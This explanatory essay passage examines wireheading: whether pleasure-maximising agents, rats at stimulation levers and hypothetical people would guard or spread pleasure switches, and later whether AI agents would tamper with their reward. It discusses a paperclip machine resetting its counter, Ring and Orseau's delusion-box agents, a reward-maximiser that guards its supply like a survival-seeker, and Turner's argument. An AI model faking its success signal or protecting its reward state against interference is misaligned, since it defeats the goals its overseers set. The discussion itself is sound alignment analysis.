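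Once the risk is down to 0.1 per cent, the owner of the switch has the same reason to reduce it to 0.01 per cent, and there is no obvious place to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a machine that only has to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always gain something by checking again that there are ten. The owner of the switch has a stronger reason to keep going, since each reduction in the risk adds to his expected pleasure.

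Argonov uses this reasoning to predict how a whole society would behave if people really do maximise pleasure, a hypothesis he does not claim to prove. He thinks the outcome depends on what pleasure is in the brain. If it depends on a concentration, such as the amount of opioid in each cubic millimetre, it will have a ceiling. People who reach the ceiling will care mostly about living longer, and will program themselves to enjoy peaceful work in medicine, security and energy production. But if pleasure depends on a total amount, a bigger brain can always hold more, so people would compete for matter and energy to make themselves larger. Argonov expects this to cause worse conflicts than money does now.

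The ceiling on pleasure might also be lower than most people imagine. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an Epicurean view on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If this is right, an electrode could not give any more pleasure to a person who is comfortable and wants for nothing. He would still have a reason to guard whatever keeps him comfortable.

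### Switches for everyone

An agent that counts everyone's pleasure equally, rather than maximising only its own, would hardly use the switch at first, because it could produce more pleasure by working to provide switches for others. Suppose it has 50 years left and that a year's work would provide switches for ten other people, who also have 50 years each. By working for that year, it would give up one year of its own pleasure and give the others 500 years between them.

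The same reasoning applies in every later year in which ten more people are waiting. Even in the last year of its life, the agent can choose between one year of pleasure for itself and 500 for others, if those ten people each have 50 years left to live. It may die without ever pressing its own switch. Bentham made the point in a verse for remembering his measures, writing of pleasures with a public purpose, "wide let them extend".

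Smart describes two brothers who differ in a similar way. One is easygoing and enjoys himself hugely. The other is ambitious and perhaps discontented, but he finds a cure for a disease or a way to improve farming, which lets countless easygoing people live contentedly. A hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure can prefer the second brother's life because it benefits others, even if the first brother has more fun.

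If everyone who received a switch spent a year providing ten more, there would be no one left to supply within ten years. The first agent would supply ten people, those ten would supply a hundred, and the tenth round would produce ten billion switches, more than enough for everyone alive. After that, the agents could make the existing switches safer. If they wanted the largest possible total of pleasure, they could also create new beings to enjoy more switches.

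Smart saw that a hedonist might be led to favour replacing most people with simpler animals. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, he writes, we ought to have fewer people and many more sheep, with just enough people left to keep the sheep idle and safe from predators. He then asks where we should stop if a fish is as good as a sheep and a beetle as good as a fish.

### Hedonium

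An agent that maximised pleasure might end up making hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Carl Shulman introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He supposes that suitable programs could feel pleasure when run on "computronium", an imagined material that computes as efficiently as possible. Hedonium is computronium that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. Some people call it "utilitronium", according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, although that word can also cover matter arranged to produce other things that utilitarians value, such as satisfied preferences.

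Shulman points out that life on Earth uses only a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and that animals' nervous systems use only a small part of that. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium, the pleasure of all the people and animals on Earth would add very little to the total.

Bostrom (2014) describes in *Superintelligence* how a machine whose final goal was pleasure might pursue it. The machine would begin with digital minds in a state of euphoria and leave out everything the pleasure didn't require, which could include memory, language, perception and the ability to plan. It might also simulate the remaining parts in less detail, look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of the same hardware.

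Suppose that a gardener with a complete mind needs 20 units of energy to enjoy 100 hedons an hour, and that a stripped-down mind needs only one unit to enjoy the same amount. The energy that supports the gardener could then support 20 stripped-down minds, which would enjoy 2,000 hedons an hour in total. A maximiser of everyone's pleasure would have to count the gardener as a waste of energy, and itself too as soon as nobody needed its work.

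A maximiser of its own pleasure would be more cautious. It could run on fewer resources by removing its memory and its ability to plan, but then it would have to trust someone else to look after the supply. It would also have to decide whether the thing that went on feeling pleasure would still be itself.

The opposite of hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible, which Shulman calls "dolorium". If *H* is the pleasure hedonium yields per unit of energy and *D* is the pain dolorium yields, the galaxy's balance of pleasure is roughly *H* times the energy spent on hedonium minus *D* times the energy spent on dolorium. Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal. In evolved animals, the worst pains may be stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal loses more descendants to a fatal injury than it gains from a single mating. This reason would not apply to hedonium, because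 nobody would be designing it to survive or breed.

Simon Knutsson replied that even if Shulman is right about the energy needed to run them, hardware for pain and hardware for pleasure may not be equally easy to make, and pain might be the easier one. A reader who commented on Shulman's essay argued that evolution favours things that reproduce, so civilisations that spend their energy on pleasure may lose out to ones that spend it on growth. Their rivals could also threaten to make dolorium unless the hedonists handed over resources, and the threat would work because the hedonists care about pain. A maximiser would therefore need to guard its supply against competitors and blackmailers as well as floods and power cuts.

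According to *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, nobody has made hedonium, tried to make it, or even drawn up a plan to make it. We don't know whether a program can feel pleasure, or how much of a mind we could remove before the pleasure disappeared.

### Can we add pleasures up?

All these sums treat pleasures as amounts that we can add, but in ordinary life it is often unclear how to add them. A man may be sure that he enjoyed both his daughter's wedding and a cold beer after mowing the lawn, yet have no idea how many beers would equal the wedding. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen thinks that we have a strong intuition that all pleasures and pains belong on one scale and an equally strong one that they don't, and that we can't give up either. He tries to reconcile them by treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension of experience.

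Even if Moen is right, being able to rank pleasures on a scale doesn't mean we can add them. We can rank days by temperature, but two days at 15 degrees don't add up to one day at 30.

The case for drinking barely relies on adding up pleasures. Each hour at the lever gives the mouse the same pleasure, so we only have to compare 72 hours with 14,000. Someone who denies that hedons exist can still agree that more hours of the same pleasure are better than fewer. The same reasoning applies to the owner who guards his supply, as long as he gives up hours at the switch to gain more hours of the same pleasure later.

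An agent deciding whether to provide switches for other people has to compare one person's pleasure with another's. But it doesn't have to add up all ten people's pleasure to see a reason for working, because even one of them would gain 50 years at the switch for the one year the agent gives up. It is enough for the agent to judge that a year at the switch is worth about the same to that person as to itself.

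The case for hedonium depends much more heavily on addition. It requires that if we divide a gardener's energy among 20 minds that can't remember, see or think, their pleasures add up to 20 times his. Bentham did not expect anyone to work through the full calculation before every moral judgement or law. He thought it enough to keep the method in view and come as close to it as we can. That advice is good enough for deciding whether to get up for a drink of water, when one total is nearly 200 times the other, but it is less reassuring for deciding whether to replace the gardener with those 20 minds.

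## Does a wirehead count as a maximiser at all?

We assumed that the mouse that stopped to drink wanted the largest lifetime total of pleasure, which made it a maximiser, and then worked out what it should do. We can't assume the same about a real rat at a lever, or about a man who lies contentedly connected to a machine. Whether they count as maximisers depends on what we mean by "maximiser". We might mean that their choices are consistent, that they choose whatever is most rewarding now, that they get the most pleasure over a lifetime, or that they compare their options with a goal in mind.

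### Consistent choices

When economists say that a person maximises utility, they often make no claim about what goes on in his head. They infer a ranking of options from his choices and call it his revealed preference. The ranking has to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, he prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitivity means that if he ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, he also ranks A at least as high as C.

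If the list of options is finite, these conditions let us score each option so that the agent always picks the highest-scoring one available. An option's score can be the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Mogenson's thirsty rats preferred current to plain water, and a sweetened drink to the same current. If they also preferred the sweetened drink to plain water, then scores of 1 for water, 2 for current and 3 for the sweetened drink describe all their choices. If they instead preferred plain water to the sweetened drink, no scores would work, because water would have to score both lower and higher than the current.

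Scores of 1, 7 and 300 would describe the rats' choices equally well, so the scores are not amounts of pleasure. The scores would also be the same whether the rats drank for pleasure, for relief or from an urge that involved no feeling. Rachlin, Green and colleagues therefore treat the economists' theory of demand more as a definition of psychological utility than as a theory of psychology in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*.

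It is also hard for an animal to fail this test. Thirsty rats chose current over water just after some free stimulation, but water over current after a long delay. We can still give the options consistent scores if we count current just after a burst and current after a long break as different options. Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, complains that rational choice is too flexible rather than wrong.

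An agent can also be inconsistent and still want as much pleasure as possible. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) notes that breaking the rules of consistency may be a good adaptation when time, knowledge or resources are scarce. For example, a man who picks his dinner in ten seconds from a menu of 200 dishes may choose differently every night, even if he only wants to enjoy his food.

Rats meet this standard quite well when the reward is brain stimulation. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let 13 rats choose between two strengths of stimulation, and later between two numbers of sugar pellets. The rats chose the larger reward more consistently when it was stimulation than when it was sugar. They may have wanted extra pellets less as they filled up, so this does not show that they were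 trying harder to maximise anything when they worked for stimulation.

The contented man at the machine passes the test too easily. If he can leave but never does, any scores that rank the switch highest will describe his choices, and if he can't leave, he makes no choices to describe.

### What a rat will trade for current

We cannot tell from a ranking how the animal arrived at it. A rat might weigh current against food, or it might follow a fixed rule, such as taking the current whenever it is strong enough to be worth having. *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation* (Conover and Shizgal, 1994) describes an experiment that can distinguish these possibilities.

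*On the neural computation of utility* describes an experiment in which rats had two empty spouts. Touching one sent a strong sugar solution straight into the rat's mouth, and touching the other delivered a burst of current to the hypothalamus. The sugar drained out of the stomach through a tube, so the rats did not fill up. One rat worked for bursts of 34 and 38 pulses when it had no alternative, but chose sugar over them when both were available. It chose stronger bursts over the sugar. A rat following the fixed rule would have taken the weaker bursts too.

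The researchers then offered sugar and a burst together on one spout, and a burst alone on the other. *On the neural computation of utility* reports that five of six rats preferred the combination to an equal burst on its own. For the rat just described, 48 pulses were enough to compete with sugar alone, but it took 68 to compete with the combination. The rat seems to have added the two rewards, which it could do only if it measured them on a common scale.

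This is good evidence that rats weigh stimulation against ordinary goods, but the common scale need not be one of pleasure, because two urges can add up just as two enjoyments can. The value of the ordinary goods also changes from hour to hour with the animal's needs, while the value of the current stays nearly constant. When the researchers closed the tube so that sugar collected in the stomach, the rats stopped preferring the combination within half an hour, and two of them came to prefer the current alone. When they depleted rats of salt, the rats chose salty water over bursts of current they would otherwise have worked for.

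Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic substitutability of electrical brain stimulation, food, and water*, asked how readily rats would replace one reward with another. Economists call two goods substitutes if people switch to whichever becomes cheaper, as an indifferent shopper does with two brands of cola. Complements, such as left and right shoes, are goods people want together, so a change in their relative price has little effect on the proportions they buy. For the rats, the price of a reward was the average number of presses needed to earn it. Green and Rachlin put different rewards on two levers, changed their relative prices and measured how far the rats shifted their pressing.

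The rats shifted most when both levers gave current, and about as much when one gave current and the other gave food or water. They shifted least when one gave food and the other water. So current could substitute for either food or water, although food and water could not substitute for each other. This is odd, because current neither feeds a rat nor quenches its thirst. *On the neural computation of utility* suggests that the current signals that the rat has received something valuable, but not what kind of thing it was.

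But the rats did not depend on the levers for all their food and water. Hursh and Roma (2016), in *Behavioral economics and the analysis of consumption and choice*, stress that animals behave very differently in a "closed economy", where they can get a commodity only by working for it, especially when the commodity is a necessity. Similarly, a person may buy fewer sandwiches at the station when the price goes up because they have food at home.

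In a closed economy, where rats can get food only by working for it, they work harder when food requires more work, so they eat about as much as before. When stimulation requires more work, they take less of it, even though they usually can't get it anywhere else. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* explains that experimenters can estimate the amount of work at which a rat is indifferent between the most rewarding stimulation and everything else it might do, such as grooming or resting. An agent that wanted only as much stimulation as possible would have no such point of indifference, because grooming would be worth nothing to it.

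McMurray and colleagues also gave five hungry rats a choice between stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. Depending on the strength of the current and the number of pellets, the rats either preferred the sugar or showed no clear preference. The currents were barely strong enough to keep a rat pressing steadily, so the result may not apply to the intense stimulation for which some rats starved themselves. But the result does show that a rat can work hard for stimulation without preferring it to everything else.

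### Going for whatever pays best now

An agent may be a maximiser in a more limited way, by always moving towards whatever currently gives it the most. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein developed this idea to explain a regularity in how animals divide their time, known as the matching law. If an animal makes *B*₁ presses on one lever and *B*₂ on another, and gets *R*₁ and *R*₂ rewards from them, then the law states that

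*B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

A pigeon that gets three-quarters of its grain from the left-hand key will make about three-quarters of its pecks there.

Herrnstein explained the matching law by proposing that the animal compares how much reward each option currently gives per press and shifts towards the better one. He called this melioration. The animal stops shifting when both options give the same reward per press, so *R*₁ / *B*₁ = *R*₂ / *B*₂. Rearranging this gives the matching law.

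Melioration can lower the total because it ignores how present choices affect later rewards. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, imagine someone with free caviar and hamburgers who enjoys caviar less the more of it he has recently eaten. Suppose the man with the roses likewise enjoys the switch less the more he has recently used it. His garden always gives him 20 hedons an hour, and the switch gives 100 − 10*h*, where *h* is the number of hours he spent at it out of the last ten.

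If he meliorates, he will use the switch more and more as long as it gives him over 20 hedons an hour. He settles at eight hours in every ten, when the switch gives him 20 an hour, the same as the garden. He then gets 200 hedons every ten hours, which is what he would have got without the switch. If he kept to four hours, the switch would give him 60 an hour, and he would get 4 × 60 + 6 × 20 = 360 hedons.

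The man who gets 200 hedons obeys the matching law, since he spends 80 per cent of his time at the switch and gets 80 per cent of his pleasure there. The man who gets 360 breaks it, because he spends 40 per cent of his time at the switch and gets two-thirds of his pleasure there. He has to walk away from the switch every day while it still gives him three times as much pleasure per hour as the garden.

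He may do even worse if the switch also spoils his other pleasures. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a workaholic whose long hours damage his family life, which makes work more attractive by comparison, so he works even more. If a wirehead's friends stop calling because he never sees them, he can end up spending most of his time on the switch even though it gives him no more pleasure than before.

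Animals often behave roughly as melioration predicts. In a typical experiment, one lever gives a reward after a certain number of presses on average, while the other rewards the first press after a certain time has passed. An animal would get the most rewards by working mainly at the first lever and visiting the timed one now and then to collect any waiting reward. Rats and pigeons visit the timed lever too often and miss between a quarter and a third of the rewards they could have had. However, pigeons in a related experiment fell somewhere between meliorating and maximising.

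People make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues describe, 17 people earned two cents for each press of either of two keys and had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The wait after one key was always two seconds shorter than after the other, but each press of that quicker key lengthened the waits after both keys for the next ten choices. The best policy was to press the slower key nearly every time. Nobody did this, and more than 40 per cent chose the quicker key at least nine times out of ten. Always pressing the quicker key would earn only 67 per cent of the maximum.

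In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) object that the experimenters know how such a game works, while the players have to find out. When they fed players' actual experience in a similar game into a mathematical model of an ideal learner, the model could also rate the quick option as better in the long run. So a person who meliorates may be trying to get the largest total and drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. This can't explain every case, because Herrnstein and colleagues found that people still tended to meliorate, though less, after the experimenters told them how to earn the most.

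Most self-stimulation experiments don't show whether a rat meliorates or maximises its total reward. If pressing now does not reduce later rewards, a meliorator and a maximiser would behave the same way, so Olds's rat that pressed for 26 hours could be either. The starving rats are more informative, because pressing through the feeding hour eventually ended all their rewards. Six of them behaved as meliorators would if the current was always more rewarding than food at that moment. But the rats that ate and survived were not necessarily planning for a long life, since they may have found food more rewarding at that moment.

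Cannon's ideal switch always gives the most pleasure on offer, so a meliorator would never leave it, even to eat. If the contented man stays connected to such a switch, his behaviour fits melioration, but he would also stay if he had arranged for someone else to feed him.

### Totals and plans

To maximise lifetime pleasure, an agent has to care how long its pleasures last. Rats seem to be poor at this, at least over short periods. Lengthening a burst of current makes it more rewarding only up to a point, after which a rat is indifferent between a longer and a shorter burst of the same strength. *On the neural computation of utility* suggests that rats remember something like the peak of the experience instead of its total.

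People's memories have a similar weakness. When patients looked back on colonoscopies that had lasted between 4 and 67 minutes, their judgements of how unpleasant the procedure had been depended on the worst pain and the pain at the end, but not on how long it had lasted. Still, a patient who knew the times in advance would surely choose the four-minute version if the pain were otherwise the same. People who neglect duration in memory will find it harder to maximise total pleasure, but they may still want to.

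In another experiment by Rossi and colleagues, four mice could keep a laser on by holding down a lever. If each second of light gave them pleasure, a maximiser would have learned to hold on. With training, the mice held the lever for less time, though they pressed it just as often. Rossi and colleagues took this as evidence that the stimulation was not immediately pleasant, but allowed that the mice might have enjoyed a change in the signal, such as a sudden drop. If so, frequent short presses could have been the best way to get pleasure, so we can't say whether these mice were maximising pleasure without knowing which part of the process they enjoyed.

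The animals do change their behaviour when its results change. Rossi and colleagues changed the rules so that the laser came on every ten seconds if a mouse left the lever alone, and pressing the lever only delayed it. The mice pressed less over the next three sessions. *On the neural computation of utility* describes a rat that would race down a runway to a lever, but lay down and yawned in the start box once it had learned that the lever no longer worked.

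Simple learning would be enough to explain what these animals do, without any planning. An animal could keep a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought and repeat the best one, with no idea why it brings reward. To show that a rat had a plan, an experimenter would have to change what the lever led to and see the rat act differently before it pressed the lever again.

A person who has never touched the switch can hear about it, compare a life with it to a life without it, and decide. Smart's electrode operator, who does a full day's work before going home to his electrodes, may be following a plan he chose this way. He is easier to recognise as a maximiser than a man who never disconnects, because we can see him give up pleasure for part of the day, perhaps to have it in the evening.

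### After the connection

Suppose a woman compares all the lives open to her, concludes that permanent connection offers the most pleasure, and has a surgeon connect her. A computer now controls the current, nurses feed her, and she no longer compares anything. She was maximising when she decided to be connected, but it isn't obvious that she is still a maximiser.

The best reason to still count the woman at the switch as a maximiser is that maximising does not require constant searching. A man who stops looking at houses after buying the one he likes best still has his preference if he would move for a better one. The woman may have no better option to look for, but if she would accept a better switch and resist anyone who tried to take hers away, she still has the disposition that makes someone a maximiser.

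But the connection may have removed that disposition. A person who takes a sleeping pill after careful thought is pursuing a good night's rest when she takes it, but once she is unconscious she is only getting the result of that choice. If the woman at the switch could not recognise a better offer or respond to a threat, she would be in much the same position. If the computer were still adjusting the current to keep her pleasure at its peak, the computer would be the maximiser.

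This second argument seems right about a wirehead who can no longer choose, since a maximiser is an agent that chooses among options. But it does not apply to every contented wirehead. Someone can lie still for years because she has no reason to move, and we would have to disturb her to learn whether she could still act.

### Enough, or as much as possible?

Even if the woman can still choose, she may not want as much pleasure as possible. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficer" for an agent that searches only until it finds an option that is good enough. If she counts 50 hedons an hour as enough and the switch gives her 100, she will stay connected, as a maximiser would, and nobody watching could tell which she was.

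Some of the laboratory animals look more like satisficers. Rossi and colleagues suggested that their mice were aiming at a certain rate of stimulation, since the mice compensated by pressing more when stimulation took more effort to get. Stein and Ray's two rats kept the current within a narrow range when they could have gone on raising it. But a maximiser could do the same if more current, or more frequent bursts, would have felt worse. We can't tell the two apart from lever presses, because they don't measure how much the agent enjoys each level of stimulation.

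Offering the woman a stronger switch is a useful test only if her pleasure can still increase. If it can't, we can offer to make it last longer instead. We might tell her that she has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the switch, and that she can reduce the risk by disconnecting for a month to repair the generator. A maximiser of lifetime pleasure will do the repairs, because she can expect to gain far more than a month of pleasure. A satisficer who has enough pleasure now, and cares only about that, will stay connected. So will a meliorator, because at every moment of the repairs the switch would give her more pleasure than working on the generator.

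A single repair doesn't show whether she is a maximiser, because a satisficer may also have a standard for safety. She might want to be 99 per cent sure of keeping the switch for another ten years, and repair the generator until she reached that level. To tell the difference, we would have to keep offering her further reductions in risk. A satisficer will refuse once the supply is safe enough for her, however little pleasure she would have to give up for the next improvement, while a maximiser will continue until she would lose more pleasure by making the next improvement than it could be expected to save. *Wireheading as containment* makes the related point about machines that a system stuck in a state of high reward has something extremely valuable to protect.

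The woman must also understand the threat and be able to do something about it. If she ignored a warning because she didn't believe it, she might still be a maximiser. She might also refuse the repairs because she cared little about next year, and still be maximising discounted pleasure, so we would need to vary how soon the danger would arrive.

The patient with the electrode in her thalamus would be difficult to classify even by this test, because she tampered with her device to get more current but also begged her relatives to limit her access to it. We can give her a consistent ranking of her options at each moment, but over the whole period she worked against herself.

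Nobody seems to have run a full version of the test on animals. Rats will press a lever to start a long train of current, and if the experimenter interrupts it, they rush back to restart it. *On the neural computation of utility* proposes offering a rat another reward at different points during the train, but taking it would stop the current at once. The size of the reward needed to tempt the rat away would measure how strongly it wanted the current to continue. This wouldn't test whether the rat would give up stimulation today to have it next month, as a maximiser of lifetime pleasure must. A rat that left a working lever to prevent a failure it had never experienced would be much better evidence of that willingness than one that pressed 2,000 times an hour.

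## Would any agent with a goal end up at the switch?

An agent that wants pleasure has an obvious reason to use a switch that supplies it. According to one argument, agents with quite different goals would also end up at switches of their own. Any agent with a goal needs some way to tell how well it is doing, such as a counter, an exam mark or a feeling of satisfaction. Raising that measure directly is usually easier than doing the work, so an agent clever enough to find out how should always tamper with it.

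If this argument is sound, we can't learn much about pleasure from the wirehead case. The man who leaves his garden for the switch might have wanted only roses and found an easy way to feel that he had plenty of them.

### The paperclip counter

Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory. A sensor adds one to a counter whenever it detects a finished clip, but it also counts some bent scraps of wire. Each month the machine lists its options, uses a model of the world to predict the results of each, and chooses the option with the highest score. If it repaired the sensor, it could detect when it was bending the wire badly and would waste less wire.

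| Option | Paperclips made | Counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as it is | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Repair the sensor, then run the factory | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Set the counter to a billion and stop work | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips scores its options by the middle column, so it repairs the sensor. It can predict that the third option would make the counter read a billion, but it scores that option at 0 because the option would produce no paperclips. A machine whose goal is a high reading scores its options by the last column, so it sets the counter and stops work. If somebody locked the counter, this machine would still leave the sensor broken, because the repair would lower the reading by 100.

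The first machine uses its estimates of how many paperclips there will be to choose an action that will produce paperclips. Someone might object that it must really be maximising the estimate, since it contains only an estimate and no paperclips. But a ship's navigator uses a chart in the same way, to choose a course that will bring the ship into harbour, and he doesn't try to get there by redrawing the ship's position beside the quay. The machine has to estimate the future counter reading too, so the reading is no easier for it to aim at than the paperclips are.

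People sometimes defend psychological hedonism with a similar argument. They say that a father knows about his daughter only through his own thoughts and feelings, so he must ultimately be trying to improve those. He does have to consult his beliefs about her when he decides what to do, but he may still be trying to improve her welfare.

A maximiser of pleasure should still accept the switch. Its goal is hedons rather than paperclips, and a working switch produces real hedons, just as a better factory produces real paperclips. Tampering with its measure of success would mean doing something like writing "1,000 hedons" in its diary for a day on which it had felt 10. It should refuse to do that for the same reason that the paperclip machine leaves its counter alone.

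### What the machine has to want and know

The first machine refuses to tamper because its goal concerns something in the world. As with the man and his roses, an observer can't tell that this is its goal while the number of paperclips and the counter reading rise together.

The machine must also understand its own counter. If its model of the world did not distinguish a rising count from a growing pile of paperclips, the machine would set the counter to a billion, believing this would make a billion paperclips. It would end up at the switch even though this was a mistake by its own standard.

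The goal the machine uses to judge a change to itself also matters. Suppose it could rewrite its goal so that it wanted everything to stay exactly as it was. The rewrite would be a complete success by the new goal, but a failure by the goal the machine has when it makes the choice, because it would give up every paperclip it might have made. The writer Brian Tomasik (2014) suggests that, roughly, agents that wirehead evaluate an action by the standards they will have afterwards, while agents that don't wirehead use the standards they have beforehand.

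### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, stated the argument for tampering mathematically. They imagined agents with unlimited computing power that learn about their environment by acting and observing the results. A "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. They asked which of four agents would use the box.

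The first agent wants reward, which reaches it as a number between 0 and 1 along with its other observations. It can program the box to make the number 1 every time. Let *P* be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that it has such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not trying it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if we generously assume that an agent without a box would always get full reward. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when

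*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

The agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists if honest work brings in an average of 0.5, and about 91 per cent sure if it brings in 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

The second agent has a goal it can reach only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. The agent counts the goal as reached when it receives certain observations, and the box can supply these. Suppose that reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and using the box to fake the observations takes three. Success is then worth 1/1,024 by the honest route and 1/8 through the box, so the agent should try the box if it thinks there is more than one chance in 128 that the box exists.

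The third agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It can program the box to show it something monotonous, such as an endless row of zeros, and never be wrong again. The fourth wants knowledge, so it looks for observations it can't predict, which rule out the most theories about its environment. The box can only send back what the agent told it to send, which teaches the agent nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent won't use the box consistently, and they recommend it as a model for artificial intelligence.

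Ring and Orseau infer that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment. This is true, but it follows from how they defined the agents, since each one judges its success entirely by its observations. The paperclip machine in the first version of the story judges by something else, so their arguments don't apply to it. The agent that wants knowledge also judges by its observations, and it avoids the box only because the box can't give it surprises. An agent may therefore refuse a switch that supplies the wrong signal without caring about anything beyond its signals.

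The agents would also live differently with the box. The one that wants reward needs to replace only one number, its reward, so it can still see the world accurately. The ones that want to reach a goal or to predict must replace what they see, and Ring and Orseau think this blindness makes them more like human drug users. The blindness becomes dangerous if the environment can damage the agent's program. In a simplified case, the agent that wants reward then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can only lose it. Its position is like that of the switch's owner who guards his power station. The agent that wants correct predictions would also like to survive, but watching for danger exposes it to surprises, which it counts as failures.

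None of these agents has to feel anything, because reward in Ring and Orseau's model is just a number that a program can set to 1. Their result is about agents that pursue a signal, so it applies to a maximiser of pleasure only if the signal is the pleasure itself.

### The rat and the dogs in the kitchen

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks the delusion box closely matches the original experiments on rats. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he points out that Ring and Orseau's first agent, like the rat, acts to increase its own reward. He notes that the comparison can't be as exact for agents without a reward signal.

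The comparison concerns only reward, so it doesn't depend on whether the rats enjoyed the current. But the agent chooses the box because it predicts what the box will do, whereas the rat comes across a lever and learns to press it, so only the agent's choice is evidence of what it wanted before it had tried the switch.

Hibbard proposes giving artificial agents goals that concern the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he introduces the idea with the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his goals, and he judges it by his model of the world, not by what he is observing at that moment. He therefore wants to avoid anything that would make the model less accurate. He can watch a film without confusion because he treats what he sees as information about a make-believe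 world.

An agent of this kind first uses its actions and observations to build a model of its environment, then scores possible futures by what they contain according to the model. Hibbard worked through a very small example in which the environment has three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and gets a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. The variables usually go through a repeating pattern, so the agent can work out the hidden one from the two it sees, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the pattern will slip. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

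This agent would gain nothing by overwriting its observations, because it doesn't score points for what it sees. It would also lose track of the pattern, so its guesses would get steadily worse. After 100 steps without looking, the chance that no slip has occurred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The agent leaves the box alone for much the same reason that the paperclip machine repairs its sensor.

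Hibbard gives two such examples and doesn't offer a general proof. He also points out that the agent needs to keep watching only because of the slips. If the pattern never changed, the agent could learn it once and would then have no reason to protect its view of the world, though it would have no reason to use the box either. Somebody also has to describe the goal before the agent has built its model, and the description must pick out the right thing in whatever model the agent builds. A machine that mistook photographs of paperclips for paperclips might fill a warehouse with photographs. Its makers wouldn't have wanted this, but the machine would still be acting on the world.

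### Why wireheads might be rare

If so many agents could profit from faking their own success, why don't animals do it more often? Tomasik suggests that most are either too simple to find out how or clever enough to see that they would lose by it.

A simple animal that learns from reward doesn't know that its brain contains a reward signal, so it can fake the signal only by accident, as when it finds a plant that acts as a drug. If such plants are common, evolution will favour animals that don't find them very rewarding. A robot built to seek light might similarly happen upon a light bulb and stay pressed against it for as long as it runs.

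Cleverer animals get some of their rewards from beliefs, such as the relief of thinking that they have escaped. Beliefs are difficult to fake because an animal can't change them at will. A gazelle chased by a lion can't just decide to believe that it is safe and enjoy a rest. An agent that understood its own mind well enough to change its beliefs would usually also understand that the lion would still be there.

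This explanation leaves out agents that want only the signal and are clever enough to find the switch. Tomasik describes such an agent's reasoning and agrees that it would rewrite its own program to report the maximum reward. How rare wireheads are therefore depends on how many clever agents have such goals. He is not confident of his conclusion, and says he has heard of artificial systems that did wirehead themselves.

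### Does an agent trained by reward want reward?

Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement. When an agent does well, the training process rewards it and adjusts it to make it more likely to act the same way again. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this does not imply that the agent wants the reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since reward changes how the agent will think and act in future.

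Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is occupied with rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens whatever led it to notice the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. Since it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it leaves the button alone.

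Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it favours agents that get a lot of it, because it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the robot's target is always the only red object in the room, training also favours robots that go to red objects. Evolution favoured creatures that passed on their genes, yet it produced people who mostly care about other things.

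Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He would keep the button out of its reach until it understood the consequences, just as he would keep cocaine out of a crib. This account fits Olds's rats quite well. A rat that has learned to press the lever wants the current, but that doesn't show that it used to eat and drink for the sake of a reward signal.

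Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He also doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, so a person might have no interest in the signal and still have a strong interest in pleasure.

His argument applies only to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. An agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and then takes the action with the highest prediction, is designed to pursue reward. Turner agrees this is true of AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, but thinks real systems will not resemble it.

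Turner's critics also think he makes too much of people's reluctance to wirehead. One reader of a later essay by Turner suggests that many people would try it if it worked reliably, and that they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward in the long run. If so, a person who refuses heroin may be maximising reward with more foresight than the addict.

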